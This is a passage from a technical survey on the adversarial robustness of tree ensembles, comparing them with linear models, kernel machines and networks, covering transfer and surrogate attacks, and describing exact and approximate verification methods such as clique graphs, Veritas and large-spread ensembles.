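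## Are tree ensembles more fragile than other classifiers?

An exact attack on trees lets researchers compare them fairly with any other classifier that also allows an exact attack. Kantchelian and colleagues used their attack to make such a comparison in 2016 and found that boosted trees and random forests were the easiest to evade of the seven models they tested.

### Seven models and two digits

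Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, using 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images. They picked 100 test images that all seven models classified correctly. For each image and model, they looked for the smallest change, measured by L0, L1, L2 and L∞, that would make the model misclassify the image.

| Model | Test error | Attack |
|---|---|---|
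| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees of depth 4) | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest (80 trees, up to depth 22) | 0.20% | Exact |
| Convex polytope machine | 0.20% | Exact |
| Network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | Best effort |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | Best effort |

The convex polytope machine gives each class the highest of thirty linear scores, much like a small maxout network. Error rates of 0.20% and 0.25% differ by only one test image, so the five non-linear models were about equally accurate.

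The two tree ensembles ranked lowest in robustness under all four distances, and changes that were negligible in L1 or L2 distance were enough to evade them. The support vector machine seemed the hardest to evade. The network and the convex polytope machine were similarly robust, and logistic regression was easier to evade with an L1 penalty than with an L2 penalty. Kantchelian and colleagues attribute the difference to the few large weights that an L1 penalty tends to produce.

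They also point out that boosted trees are extremely non-linear and yet were easier to evade than the network. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that networks are fragile because they are nearly linear. The results for trees show that a classifier can be fragile without being linear, but they don't explain why networks are fragile.

The trees' L1 and L2 distances are probably low because a tree ignores how far an input is past a threshold. Suppose a black pixel has the value 0 and a stump tests whether it is below 0.01. Raising the pixel to 0.02 changes the stump's output as much as turning it fully white. In a linear classifier, the same small change has only 2% of the effect of turning it white.

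### How far the result reaches

In the benchmark, the solver found the true minimal evasion distance for the trees, both logistic regressions and the convex polytope machine, so the trees were certainly more fragile than the other three models on these images. For the network and the support vector machine, Kantchelian and colleagues used gradient descent under L1, L2 and L∞, which gives only an upper bound on the distance. A better attack on these two models could narrow their gap to the trees or even close it.

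This matters most for the support vector machine, since gradient descent can get trapped when the Gaussian kernel is narrow. The L0 attack is less prone to this problem because it changes pixels one at a time and tries a grid of values for each, without following a gradient. The support vector machine was still the most robust classifier under this attack, but the search was greedy and could also have missed smaller attacks.

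Kantchelian and colleagues wanted the most accurate model of each kind, so they chose each model's settings by its error on the test set. The error rates in the table therefore probably understate the error on new images. A more serious problem is that they chose the settings for accuracy alone and tested one model per setting, so the benchmark compares seven particular models and can't show how much robustness varies within a family.

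It also covers a single image task, where all features are pixels on the same scale. Trees are usually applied to tables, where the choice of scale is partly arbitrary, and this choice affects trees in an unusual way. Suppose we replace every pixel value with its square root and convert the thresholds to match. The stump's threshold moves from 0.01 to 0.1, so a black pixel must now change ten times as much to cross it. The stump still classifies every image as before, but its measured robustness under L1, L2 or L∞ has changed only because of the units. L0 avoids this problem because it only counts the features that change.

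### Do attacks transfer between families?

An input altered to fool one model often fools another, an effect called transfer. An attacker can therefore make such inputs on a surrogate model without knowing what kind of model the target is. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured transfer between five classifiers trained on the MNIST digits: a deep network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a single decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They altered 10,000 test images to fool each model, gave them to all the others, and tabulated the error rates by source and target model.

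The decision tree did worst as a target, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29% depending on which model the images were altered to fool, compared with 0.82% to 38.27% for the deep network. Images made to fool logistic regression fooled the tree in 87.42% of cases and the support vector machine in 91.43%. A majority vote of all five models was wrong on up to 44.14% of the altered images.

The matrix provides much less evidence about trees as a source. Papernot and colleagues adjusted the other attacks to make changes with an average L1 size of 11.5%, but they could not adjust the attack on the tree, which made changes averaging 1.05%. Images made to fool the tree were therefore about eleven times closer to the originals. If they rarely fool other models, that may be only because the changes are small.

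The same problem affects a second experiment, in which Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images. Attacks transferred between logistic regression models more than 94% of the time and between deep networks at least 49% of the time, but less often between trees. Papernot and colleagues suggest that trees may resist transfer because they have no gradient. A simpler explanation is that the attack moves a pixel just past one tree's threshold, and another tree's threshold may be elsewhere.

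High error rates when trees are the target also don't necessarily show that the attack's specific pattern of changes transferred. The fast gradient sign attack shifted pixels by up to 0.25, enough to cross every threshold near zero, and random shifts of that size might have caused many of the same mistakes. A single tree is also a poor proxy for an ensemble of hundreds.

#### Imitating a tree

In a real attack, the attacker must first train the surrogate. Papernot and colleagues started with 100 test images labelled by the target. In each round, they shifted every image slightly in the direction that most changed the surrogate's output for that label, queried the target for the new images' labels, and retrained the surrogate on the larger set. This doubles the number of images each round, so they also tested a version that adds only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third. Over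 ten rounds, that version needed 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

Deep-network surrogates agreed with the other four kinds of target on 77% to 89% of test images, but with the decision tree on only 49% to 63%. Logistic regression surrogates agreed with the tree on at most 42%. The tree was therefore the hardest target to imitate, yet attacks built for other models fooled it more often than any other target. An attacker doesn't need an accurate copy of a model if its predictions change in response to almost any large change in the input.

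Papernot and colleagues used a logistic regression surrogate and 800 queries to make a classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of altered digits, and one hosted by Google 88.94%. Neither result can be attributed to tree ensembles, because Amazon's service used logistic regression and Google had not disclosed its method.

Later findings on trees as a target are mixed. Yang and colleagues reported that inputs made to evade models with gradients often fail against trees. But in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate XGBoost and found that inputs made to evade the network also evaded XGBoost. Their surrogate agreed with XGBoost on about 98% to 99% of unaltered inputs, far more than in the 2016 experiments. The imitation task was easier, with two classes instead of ten and access to the target's probabilities instead of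 only its labels. The attack may work because the surrogate is trained on the target's own outputs. The evidence on trees as a source still comes mostly from the 2016 matrix, in which the attacks were unequal.

Nobody has fully explained why transfer happens. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports a proposal that vulnerability comes from the data. If a dataset contains patterns that predict the label but are easy to disturb, different kinds of classifier will learn the same ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2016 error rates depended strongly on the target. Another survey, *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), cites experiments in which adversarial examples did not always transfer.

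### Kernel machines and networks in 2026

The other notable result of the 2016 benchmark was that the support vector machine did well. Yadav and colleagues compared kernel machines with networks on five image datasets and three tabular ones. Besides support vector machines, they tested kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression, which use the same kind of score but fit it with a squared or logistic loss. They chose each model's settings by its accuracy on unaltered validation data. For the image tasks, they ran two gradient attacks and reported the lower of the two robust accuracies.

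They conclude that kernel machines are consistently more robust than neural networks without adversarial training, with gaps of up to about 40 percentage points with ten classes and 70 with two. In their detailed results for L∞ attacks, this advantage depends on the dataset and the attack budget. LeNet is a small convolutional network and WideResNet a much larger one. The entries are accuracies in per cent, and the budgets are in grey levels out of 255.

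| Model | FashionMNIST: no attack | Budget 8 | Budget 20 | KMNIST: no attack | Budget 8 | Budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, Laplacian | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Support vector machine, Laplacian | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
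| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |

On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, all three kernel machines are far ahead of the two networks at both budgets. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, both networks are ahead at a budget of 8. At a budget of 20, the two Laplacian machines lead, but the Gaussian support vector machine is still behind LeNet.

Kernel machines also differ greatly in robustness. On KMNIST with a budget of 40, Yadav and colleagues report 73.4% for kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel and 12.5% for ridge regression with the same type of kernel. Two networks adversarially trained against a budget of only 16 scored 28.0% and 20.1%. The robustness of kernel logistic regression comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. On FashionMNIST, it classified 87.0% of them correctly, compared with 90.5% for LeNet.

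Yadav and colleagues found that kernel machines had a slight advantage over fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They tested five pairs of classes, and kernel machines did better on four of them, by up to 4 points. LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines under the L2 norm.

#### Were the gradients misleading?

To check for misleading gradients, Yadav and colleagues used SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from pairs of queries. It draws a random vector Δ whose entries are all +1 or −1, and computes

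slope estimate = Δ × [J(x + αΔ, y) − J(x − αΔ, y)] / 2α

where J is the loss, as before, and α is a small step. It then averages the result over 16 or 32 such vectors. If SPSA finds more evading inputs than the ordinary gradient attack, the gradient has been misleading.

The gradient attack was weaker than SPSA against random-feature classifiers with a Laplacian kernel, which approximate a kernel machine with a large set of random functions. On KMNIST with a budget of 8, one of these classifiers kept 84.6% accuracy under the gradient attack and 30.1% under SPSA. SPSA was the weaker attack against the other models. Kernel ridge regression on FashionMNIST, for example, kept 78.6% under SPSA and 66.3% under the gradient attack.

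Passing this check is weaker evidence than it may seem. The steps were at most 0.001 per pixel, so where the score is nearly flat, SPSA gets as little information as the gradient attack does. Yadav and colleagues found that narrower Laplacian kernels generally gave higher robust accuracy. But Han and Rubinstein showed that narrow kernels can also make gradient attacks fail, so some of the measured advantage could reflect failed attacks. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their main attacks were designed for neural networks, but they think it unlikely that they greatly overestimated robustness, because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces.

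Some of their results conflict with earlier work. They cite a 2021 thesis by Wang that found support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels not robust. Tuning may explain this conflict. They also cite a theoretical analysis by Hassani and Javanmard in which adding more random features makes a classifier less robust, but in their own experiments more features made Gaussian random-feature classifiers more robust. They suggest that the theory's assumptions about the data are too pessimistic.

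#### Results on tables

For the three tabular datasets, Yadav and colleagues used the CaFA attack, which learns rules that valid rows satisfy and repairs altered rows that break them. They compared a fully connected network with kernel ridge regression and with a recursive feature machine, a kernel machine that learns which features to weight most heavily. The table shows accuracy in per cent before the attack and after the repair step, with a budget of 0.03.

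| Dataset | Network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.8 → 38.1 | 92.6 → 36.8 | 95.2 → 56.4 |
| Bank Marketing | 87.8 → 80.8 | 89.7 → 85.6 | 89.7 → 66.2 |
| Adult | 84.3 → 61.3 | 72.4 → 45.4 | 80.8 → 33.7 |

Each model comes first on one dataset. On Adult, a table of census records, the network beat both kernel machines at every attack budget, and Yadav and colleagues can't yet explain why. The network already had part of its lead over ridge regression before the attack, but the recursive feature machine started less than 4 points behind the network and ended almost 28 behind.

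Small differences in this table mean little, because accuracy after an attack is measured only on the altered rows that satisfy the rules. With a budget of 0.01, the network's accuracy on Bank Marketing rose from 87.8% to 90.3% before the repair step, presumably because different rows were scored. Yadav and colleagues did not test trees and leave a comparison with gradient-boosted trees on tabular data to future work.

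### XGBoost and tabular foundation models

Nassiri and colleagues did attack trees on tabular data. They compared XGBoost with two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. These are large networks pretrained on other data, which predict the label of each new row from a set of labelled rows without further training. All three models had to detect hostile network traffic in two datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. In each of five trials, the models received 2,000 labelled rows and classified 1,000 others, almost always correctly.

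Nassiri and colleagues trained a separate surrogate network for each model, with two hidden layers of 128 units. They ran a 50-step gradient attack on the surrogate, with L∞ budgets from 0.05 to 0.50 standard deviations per feature, and gave the altered rows to the real model. The evasion rate is the share of correctly classified rows whose label changed. They also added random noise within the same budget and subtracted the share of labels it changed from the evasion rate. The difference measures how much the attack gained from choosing its direction.

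| Model | CIC-IDS2017: gap | N-BaIoT: gap |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Largest, 0.385, at budget 0.30 | Largest, 0.520, at budget 0.10 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | Largest, 0.380, at budget 0.20 | Largest, 0.543, at budget 0.30 |
| TabICL | 0.351 at budget 0.05, 0.006 at 0.50 | 0.001 at budget 0.05, 0.514 at 0.50 |

The largest gaps for XGBoost and TabPFN-2.5 were almost the same, but they occurred at different budgets. On N-BaIoT, XGBoost's gap peaked at a budget of 0.10, and TabPFN-2.5's peaked at three times that budget. On CIC-IDS2017, the order was reversed, and TabICL was already easy to evade at the smallest budget.

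A small gap between the success rates of an attack and random noise does not mean a model is robust, because noise alone may fool it often. At a budget of 0.50 on CIC-IDS2017, noise fooled TabICL almost as often as the attack did. XGBoost was also sensitive to noise. On N-BaIoT with the same budget, the attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's correct labels and noise changed 26.1%.

The experiment shows that all three models are vulnerable, but it is a poor basis for ranking them because the surrogate attack may have missed more evading inputs for one model than for another. For XGBoost, an exact attack or one that moves from leaf to leaf would probably find evading inputs that this one missed. Nassiri and colleagues also used XGBoost's default settings almost unchanged. They let the attacker alter every feature freely, so some of the altered rows may describe impossible traffic.

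### Which rankings hold

The best-supported ranking has tree ensembles as less robust than linear classifiers and the convex polytope machine. It is based on exact attacks and held under all four distances, but it covers only two digits and one set of trained models. The 2016 ranking of trees as less robust than networks and Gaussian support vector machines also held under all four distances, but the attacks on the networks and Gaussian support vector machines were weaker. None of the later comparisons repeats the 2016 ranking on tabular data.

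Whether kernel machines or networks are more robust depends on the dataset, the budget and the loss function. Kernel machines lead on FashionMNIST by so much that the result would reverse only if misleading gradients accounted for most of the lead. On KMNIST and Adult, networks lead in some settings. Neither random forests nor boosted trees are consistently more robust than the other. In Rajhans and Khawarev's tests with Square Attack, forests looked more robust than XGBoost on three datasets and less robust on the fourth.

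A stronger comparison would test an attack on the tree ensemble against a certified bound for the support vector machine. If the attack succeeds with a smaller change than the one certified as harmless for the support vector machine, the trees are more fragile on that input, even if the attacks on the support vector machine are weak.

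## Can a tree ensemble be proved robust around a given input?

Suppose an input has a negative score and the attacker needs a positive one. The input is certified if the highest score the attacker can reach within the budget is still negative. The exact program of Kantchelian and colleagues can determine this, but it may take an hour for a single input. Faster methods calculate an upper bound on that highest score. A negative bound certifies the input, but a positive one is inconclusive because the true maximum may still be negative.

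The crudest bound treats each tree separately. It takes the highest leaf value that the input can reach in each tree within the budget, and adds these values up. Two invented trees show where it fails:

| | x₁ below 0.5 | x₁ at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree A | +1 | −2 |
| Tree B | −2 | +1 |
| Sum | −1 | −1 |

For an input with x₁ = 0.45 and an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can move x₁ anywhere from 0.35 to 0.55 and so can reach both leaves of both trees. The crude bound is +2, although the sum is −1 everywhere, because no single input can reach the best leaf of both trees. One of those leaves lies below 0.5 and the other above it. With a budget of 0.04, x₁ stays below 0.5, only one leaf per tree is reachable, and the bound is −1, which matches the true sum. The crude bound therefore works for very small budgets and gets worse as more thresholds come within the attacker's reach.

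### A graph of overlapping boxes

Chen and colleagues rule out impossible combinations of leaves with a graph. It has a node for every leaf that the input can reach within the budget, and an edge between two nodes if their leaf boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so edges only connect leaves of different trees. A clique is a set of nodes in which every two are connected. If a clique has one leaf from every tree, the attacker can produce a score equal to the sum of its leaf values. For trees A and B, the graph has four nodes and two edges, which join A's +1 to B's −2 and A's −2 to B's +1. The leaf values in each clique add up to −1, so the input is certified.

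Checking pairs is enough because if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them have a point in common. On any one feature, each box covers an interval. Every other interval overlaps the one that starts furthest to the right and starts no later than it does, so it must extend past that starting point. The values just beyond that point therefore lie in all the intervals. The same holds for every feature, so choosing one such value for each gives a point in all the boxes. Other shapes lack this property. For example, three thin strips can cross in pairs to form a triangle and still have no common point. The inputs within an L∞ budget also form a box, so the common point can always be one that the attacker is allowed to reach.

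Chen and colleagues list the cliques by starting with two trees and merging each overlapping pair of leaves into a single node, whose box is the intersection of the leaves' boxes and whose value is the sum of their values. They then combine these nodes with the leaves of the third tree, and so on through the remaining trees. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the time needed grows at most in proportion to the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. With 100 trees of 16 leaves and only two features, n^K is about 10¹²⁰, but (2Kn)^d is only about 10 million, so verification is feasible when there are very few features. With the 28 features of HIGGS, even the smaller bound is about 10⁹⁸.

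### Merging trees in groups

For larger problems, Chen and colleagues stop before combining all the trees. Their multi-level method divides the trees into small groups, lists the cliques within each group, and adds up the best total from each. The sum is still an upper bound, because it ignores only the conflicts between groups. The next level merges groups into larger ones, which can only tighten the bound. If the method runs until one group remains, the result is exact.

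Suppose a third tree, C, outputs +0.8 if x₁ is below 0.5 and −0.5 otherwise. The crude bound for the three trees is 1 + 1 + 0.8 = +2.8. If the method merges A with B, their best total is −1, and adding C's best leaf gives −0.2, which certifies the input. If it merges A with C instead, their best total is +1.8, and adding B's best leaf gives +2.8 again, which is no tighter than the crude bound.

Chen and colleagues converted these bounds into certified distances with a ten-step binary search over the L∞ budget. The table compares these distances with the exact program's results on boosted trees that had no robust training. Features range from 0 to 1, and the figures are averages per input.

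| Dataset | Trees | Minimal evasion distance | Certified distance | Exact program | Multi-level method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Covtype | 80 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 355 s | 3.4 s |
| Webspam | 100 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.4 s |
| MNIST, ten digits | 200 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 367 s | 5.1 s |
| HIGGS | 300 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.3 s |
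| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 23 s | 0.6 s |

On all nine datasets, the certified distance was between 66% and 100% of the minimal evasion distance. The comparison is rougher for covtype, HIGGS and the ten-digit task, because the exact program was so slow that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 50 inputs instead of 500. They also tried a simpler shortcut, letting the exact program's yes-or-no variables take fractional values. This took almost as long as the exact program on the largest problems and certified less than a third of the minimal evasion distance on every dataset.

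A variant of the multi-level method also accounts for conflicts between neighbouring groups. On HIGGS, it raised the certified distance from 0.0022 to 0.0023 but took 22 seconds instead of 1.3.

The method works for any box of allowed inputs, so each feature can have its own perturbation limit. Chen and colleagues used this to find the pixels in an image of a digit that an attacker could set to any value without changing the label, provided the other pixels stayed the same.

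### A search that starts with the most promising leaves

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, identify two weaknesses in the multi-level method. It merges trees without checking whether the merge will improve the bound, as with A and C. It also takes very few steps, each much harder than the one before. With 100 trees merged in pairs, seven levels give the exact answer, but the program usually runs out of time or memory after the first few.

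Their program, Veritas, builds combinations one leaf at a time. A partial combination contains one leaf from each of the first m trees, and the boxes of these leaves must overlap. Veritas ranks partial combinations by

f = (sum of the leaf values chosen so far) + (sum, over the remaining trees, of the best leaf value still compatible with them)

The second sum may be too high, because the best leaves of two remaining trees may conflict, but it is never too low. The highest f on the list is therefore an upper bound on the ensemble's score. Veritas repeatedly takes the partial combination with the highest f and extends it by one tree. When a complete combination reaches the top of the list, it has the highest score possible. This is A* search, a standard method for finding shortest routes, adapted to find the largest total.

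With trees A, B and C, the search starts from an empty combination with f = 2.8. Choosing A's +1 leaf limits x₁ to values below 0.5, where B outputs −2 and C outputs +0.8, so f = −0.2. If the search chooses A's −2 leaf instead, B's +1 and C's −0.5 remain, so f = −1.5. The highest f after this step is −0.2, so the search certifies the input before completing any combination.

Veritas can also produce evading inputs before it finishes. To do this, it multiplies the second sum by a factor below 1, which favours combinations that are nearly complete. A completed combination corresponds to real inputs, so its score is a lower bound on the maximum. If the lower bound is positive, Veritas has found an evading input. If neither bound shows whether an evading input exists, a longer search may.

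For a classifier with more than two classes, a verification program compares the predicted class with each of the others. A boosted classifier for ten digits has a separate group of trees for each digit and chooses the digit with the highest total. To check whether a 4 can become a 9, the program subtracts the trees for 4 from the trees for 9 and treats the result as one ensemble, whose score is negative as long as 4 is ahead. Suppose the scores are 3.1 for 4 and 2.2 for 9, so the difference is −0.9. If the upper bound on the difference within the budget is −0.2, no allowed change can put 9 ahead. The program repeats this for the other eight digits, and the certified distance for the image is the smallest of the nine results.

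Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the multi-level method on such a ten-digit classifier, with 50 trees of depth 5. They ran 1,260 binary searches, each for a random image and a random wrong digit, and allowed ten seconds per step. Veritas found a tighter bound on the score at every step, but this improved the final certified distance in only 15.5% of the searches. In 99% of the searches, Veritas proved that its distance was the largest possible. It reached the multi-level method's bound faster in 98% of the steps, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%.

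### How large an ensemble can be checked?

A third approach, abstract interpretation, starts with a box containing all allowed inputs and splits it at each test in the trees. Splitting a box at a threshold gives two smaller boxes, so under L∞ the boxes represent the allowed inputs exactly. Under L1 or L2, the allowed region is not a box, and the smallest box around it includes inputs that the attacker cannot reach. For example, with an L1 budget of 0.1, the box includes inputs where two features each change by 0.1, a total change of 0.2.

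Ranzato and Zanella, who had used abstract interpretation on support vector machines, applied it to tree ensembles in a program called Silva. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, tested Silva on a random forest that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s. The forest had 101 trees of depth at most 6, and the L∞ budget was 0.015. Of about 4,200 test images, 434 were still undecided after one second each, which left the forest's robust accuracy between 62% and 72%. With a minute per image, 190 were undecided. With three minutes, 166 were, and extending the limit to ten minutes settled none of them. With only 4 gigabytes of memory, Silva failed on 342 images.

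Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, measured how the exact program's running time depends on the size of a random forest, using forests of 5 to 125 trees with maximum depths of 3 to 9. For each forest, they searched for the L∞ budget at which an attacker could evade it on 10% of the test inputs it classified correctly, with a limit of 12 hours on one processor core. The running time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both depth and number of trees. Once a forest had enough trees, adding more had little effect on the budget they found. On the larger datasets, forests with deeper trees were easier to evade.

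Larger ensembles had already been verified before 2025, and size alone is a poor guide to how hard an ensemble is to verify. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the exact program took 23 seconds per image for 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4, but 68 minutes per input for 300 boosted trees of depth 8. Devos and colleagues tested Veritas on ensembles of 25 to 500 trees with depths from 3 to 8. In these tests, Veritas searched for the highest output under random limits on the features, which can be harder than certifying a small region around one input. With 30 seconds per problem, it found the exact answer three to five times as often as the multi-level method, but many problems remained unsolved.

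Many boosted models in ordinary use are no larger than this. For example, Devos and colleagues describe a model with 126 trees of depth 10 that predicts whether a football team will score within the next ten actions. Random forests often have much deeper trees. The Python library scikit-learn builds 100 trees with no depth limit by default, while Gerlach and colleagues stopped at depth 9. Exact verification is still possible with deep trees, as Kantchelian and colleagues showed with their two-digit forest, but Cascioli and colleagues' runs on forests often reached their time limit.

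### Easy and hard cases

*On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows how the difficulty of exact verification depends on the model and the norm used to measure the perturbation.

| Model | L∞ | L0 | L1 or L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Linear time | Linear time | Linear time |
| Ensemble of stumps | Polynomial time | Little more than linear time | NP-complete |
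| Ensemble of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

For a single tree, an exhaustive search through its leaf boxes is enough. Ensembles of stumps are easy under L∞ because each stump tests only one feature. Andriushchenko and Hein use this to calculate the exact worst case, adding together all the stumps that test the same feature to get one step function per feature. Under L∞, changing one feature does not use up the budget for another, so the worst total is the sum of each feature's worst value. Trees A, B and C are all stumps on x₁, and adding them gives −0.2 below 0.5 and −1.5 above it, without any graph or search.

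The three stumps attacked earlier with the exact program use two features. Their combined step functions are:

| Feature | Interval | Total |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | below 0.5 | −2.5 |
| x₁ | at least 0.5 but below 0.6 | +0.5 |
| x₁ | at least 0.6 | +2 |
| x₂ | below 0.4 | −1 |
| x₂ | at least 0.4 | +2 |

For the input (0.45, 0.32) and a budget of 0.07, x₁ can rise to 0.52 and x₂ to 0.39. The worst total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the input is certified. With a budget of 0.08, x₂ can reach 0.4 and the total can rise to +2.5.

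Under L0, the program calculates how much the attacker could gain by setting each feature to its most damaging value, and picks the features with the largest gains. For the three stumps, changing x₁ alone is enough.

Under L1 or L2, all the features share one budget, and there may be several possible changes to each feature. With L1, raising x₁ to 0.5 uses 0.05 and gains 3, raising x₁ to 0.6 uses 0.15 and gains 4.5, and raising x₂ to 0.4 uses 0.08 and gains 3. Choosing the best combination is a knapsack problem, like the spammer's choice of words, and Wang and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete. They also give a fast approximation that divides the budget into small units and uses dynamic programming. It rounds in the attacker's favour, so it may fail to certify a robust input but never certifies a vulnerable one.

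On five datasets with ensembles of 20 stumps, this approximation was 40 to 120 times faster than the exact program, which certified at most an additional 0.1% of the test inputs. For ensembles of 20 deeper trees, Wang and colleagues extended the multi-level method to L1, with similar accuracy but smaller speedups of 2 to 8 times. The extension needs an extra check because the region within an L1 budget is not a box. For example, an attacker starting from (0, 0) with a budget of 0.15 can reach a leaf that requires x₁ ≥ 0.1 or one that requires x₂ ≥ 0.1. The two leaf boxes overlap, but reaching both at once takes a total change of 0.2.

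The L0 results show that a robustness certificate for one distance may mean little for another. These stump ensembles had all been trained to resist L∞ attacks. On the task of telling 2s from 6s, 26% of test images were either already misclassified or could be made so by changing one pixel. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, every test input was either already misclassified or could be made so by changing one feature.

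### Keeping thresholds apart

Another option is to train only ensembles that are easy to verify. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues call an ensemble *large-spread* if, whenever two different trees test the same feature, their thresholds are more than twice the attacker's budget apart. A feature can move by at most the budget in either direction, so it cannot cross thresholds in two different trees. Attacks on different trees therefore change different features and cannot interfere with each other.

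Trees A and B violate this condition because both have a threshold at 0.5. If B's threshold were at 0.8 and the budget were 0.1, they would satisfy it. From x₁ = 0.45, the attacker could then cross A's threshold but not B's. Under L0, a changed feature can take any value, so the condition holds only if the trees share no features.

In the 2023 study, the trees decide by majority vote. To verify an input, the program finds, for each tree, the smallest change to the input that makes that tree vote for the wrong class. It then sorts these changes by size and combines just enough of the smallest ones to form a majority. Suppose an ensemble has five trees, and the changes needed are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.3. An attacker needs three votes, and the three smallest changes combine to 0.10 under L1, 0.062 under L2 and 0.05 under L∞. Under any of these norms, the running time grows almost linearly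 with the size of the ensemble.

Ordinary forests do not meet the condition. In the datasets that Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues tried, any two trees had thresholds too close together because all the trees relied on the same important features. Their training program therefore builds more trees than it needs, picks those that conflict least, and randomly shifts apart the thresholds that still conflict. If that fails, it can divide the features among several groups of trees. The table compares the resulting ensembles with ordinary forests, both with 101 trees of depth at most 6, at the largest L∞ budget tested for each dataset.

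| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy: ordinary → large-spread | Robust accuracy: ordinary → large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.015 | 99% → 99% | 62–72% → 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 0.015 | 96% → 92% | 50–52% → 89% |
| REWEMA (malware) | 0.015 | 98% → 88% | 78% → 88% |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94% → 85% | 81% → 82% |

On the digits, the restriction made the ensemble much more robust without reducing its accuracy. On webspam, accuracy fell by nine points and robust accuracy rose by only one. Accuracy fell less with smaller budgets, which allow thresholds to be closer together. With a budget of 0.0002, accuracy on webspam fell from 94% to 91%.

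Verifying the whole set of 2s and 6s took 129 seconds and left no image undecided. For the ordinary forest, Silva needed more than six hours with a limit of two minutes per image, and left 168 undecided. The spacing between thresholds depends on the budget chosen before training, so the thresholds may be too close together for the guarantee to hold if the defender later verifies against a larger budget.

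*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to boosting, where trees contribute scores instead of votes. Under L∞, the program only has to pick the best reachable leaf in each tree and add up the values. This is the crude bound again, but it is exact here because the chosen leaves cannot conflict. The running time is proportional to the number of nodes.

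Under other distances, the attacker must weigh the size of each change against what it gains, which is again a knapsack problem. Calzavara and colleagues prove that verification remains NP-hard for L0, L1 and L2 even for large-spread boosted ensembles. The problem is easy with majority voting because every turned vote counts the same, so it is always best to turn the votes that need the smallest changes first. For boosted trees under L0, a dynamic program takes time proportional to the number of trees, times the number of features the attacker may change, times 2 to the power of the depth. This product is only 32,000 for 100 trees of depth 6 and five changeable features. The L1 and L2 versions need whole numbers, so they multiply the distances by a power of ten, and high precision makes them slow.

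To train such ensembles, Calzavara and colleagues modified LightGBM, a boosting program, so that each new tree avoids thresholds too close to those in earlier trees. As the ensemble grows, fewer thresholds remain available, so training may have to stop early. They report that the models are still accurate enough for practical use, and that verification is up to 100 times faster than with existing methods on ordinary boosted trees.

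### Averaging over noise

Smoothing leaves the classifier's thresholds unchanged but bases each prediction on the outputs for all noisy copies of the input. A small change to the input changes the distribution of these copies only slightly, so a clear majority for one class certifies that small enough changes cannot alter the prediction. For a neural network, one usually has to estimate the majority from many random samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) avoids sampling. Stumps that test the same feature combine into one step function, and the noise distribution gives the exact probability that the noisy feature falls into each interval. The certificate therefore holds with certainty. The method can also certify changes to numerical and categorical features together.

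Suppose the stumps on one feature classify a payment as fraudulent only if the feature is between 0.50 and 0.54. A fraudulent payment at 0.51 can evade this classifier by moving to 0.49, and a legitimate one at 0.49 can become a false alarm by moving to 0.51. Adding uniform noise of up to 0.2 in either direction to a value of 0.49 gives a value between 0.29 and 0.69, an interval of width 0.4, which falls in the fraud range with probability 0.04/0.4 = 10%. Shifting the input by δ changes this probability by at most δ/0.4, so an attacker would have to move the feature by at least 0.16 to raise it to 50%. With the same noise on every feature, δ becomes the sum of the absolute shifts, so the certificate covers L1 distance.

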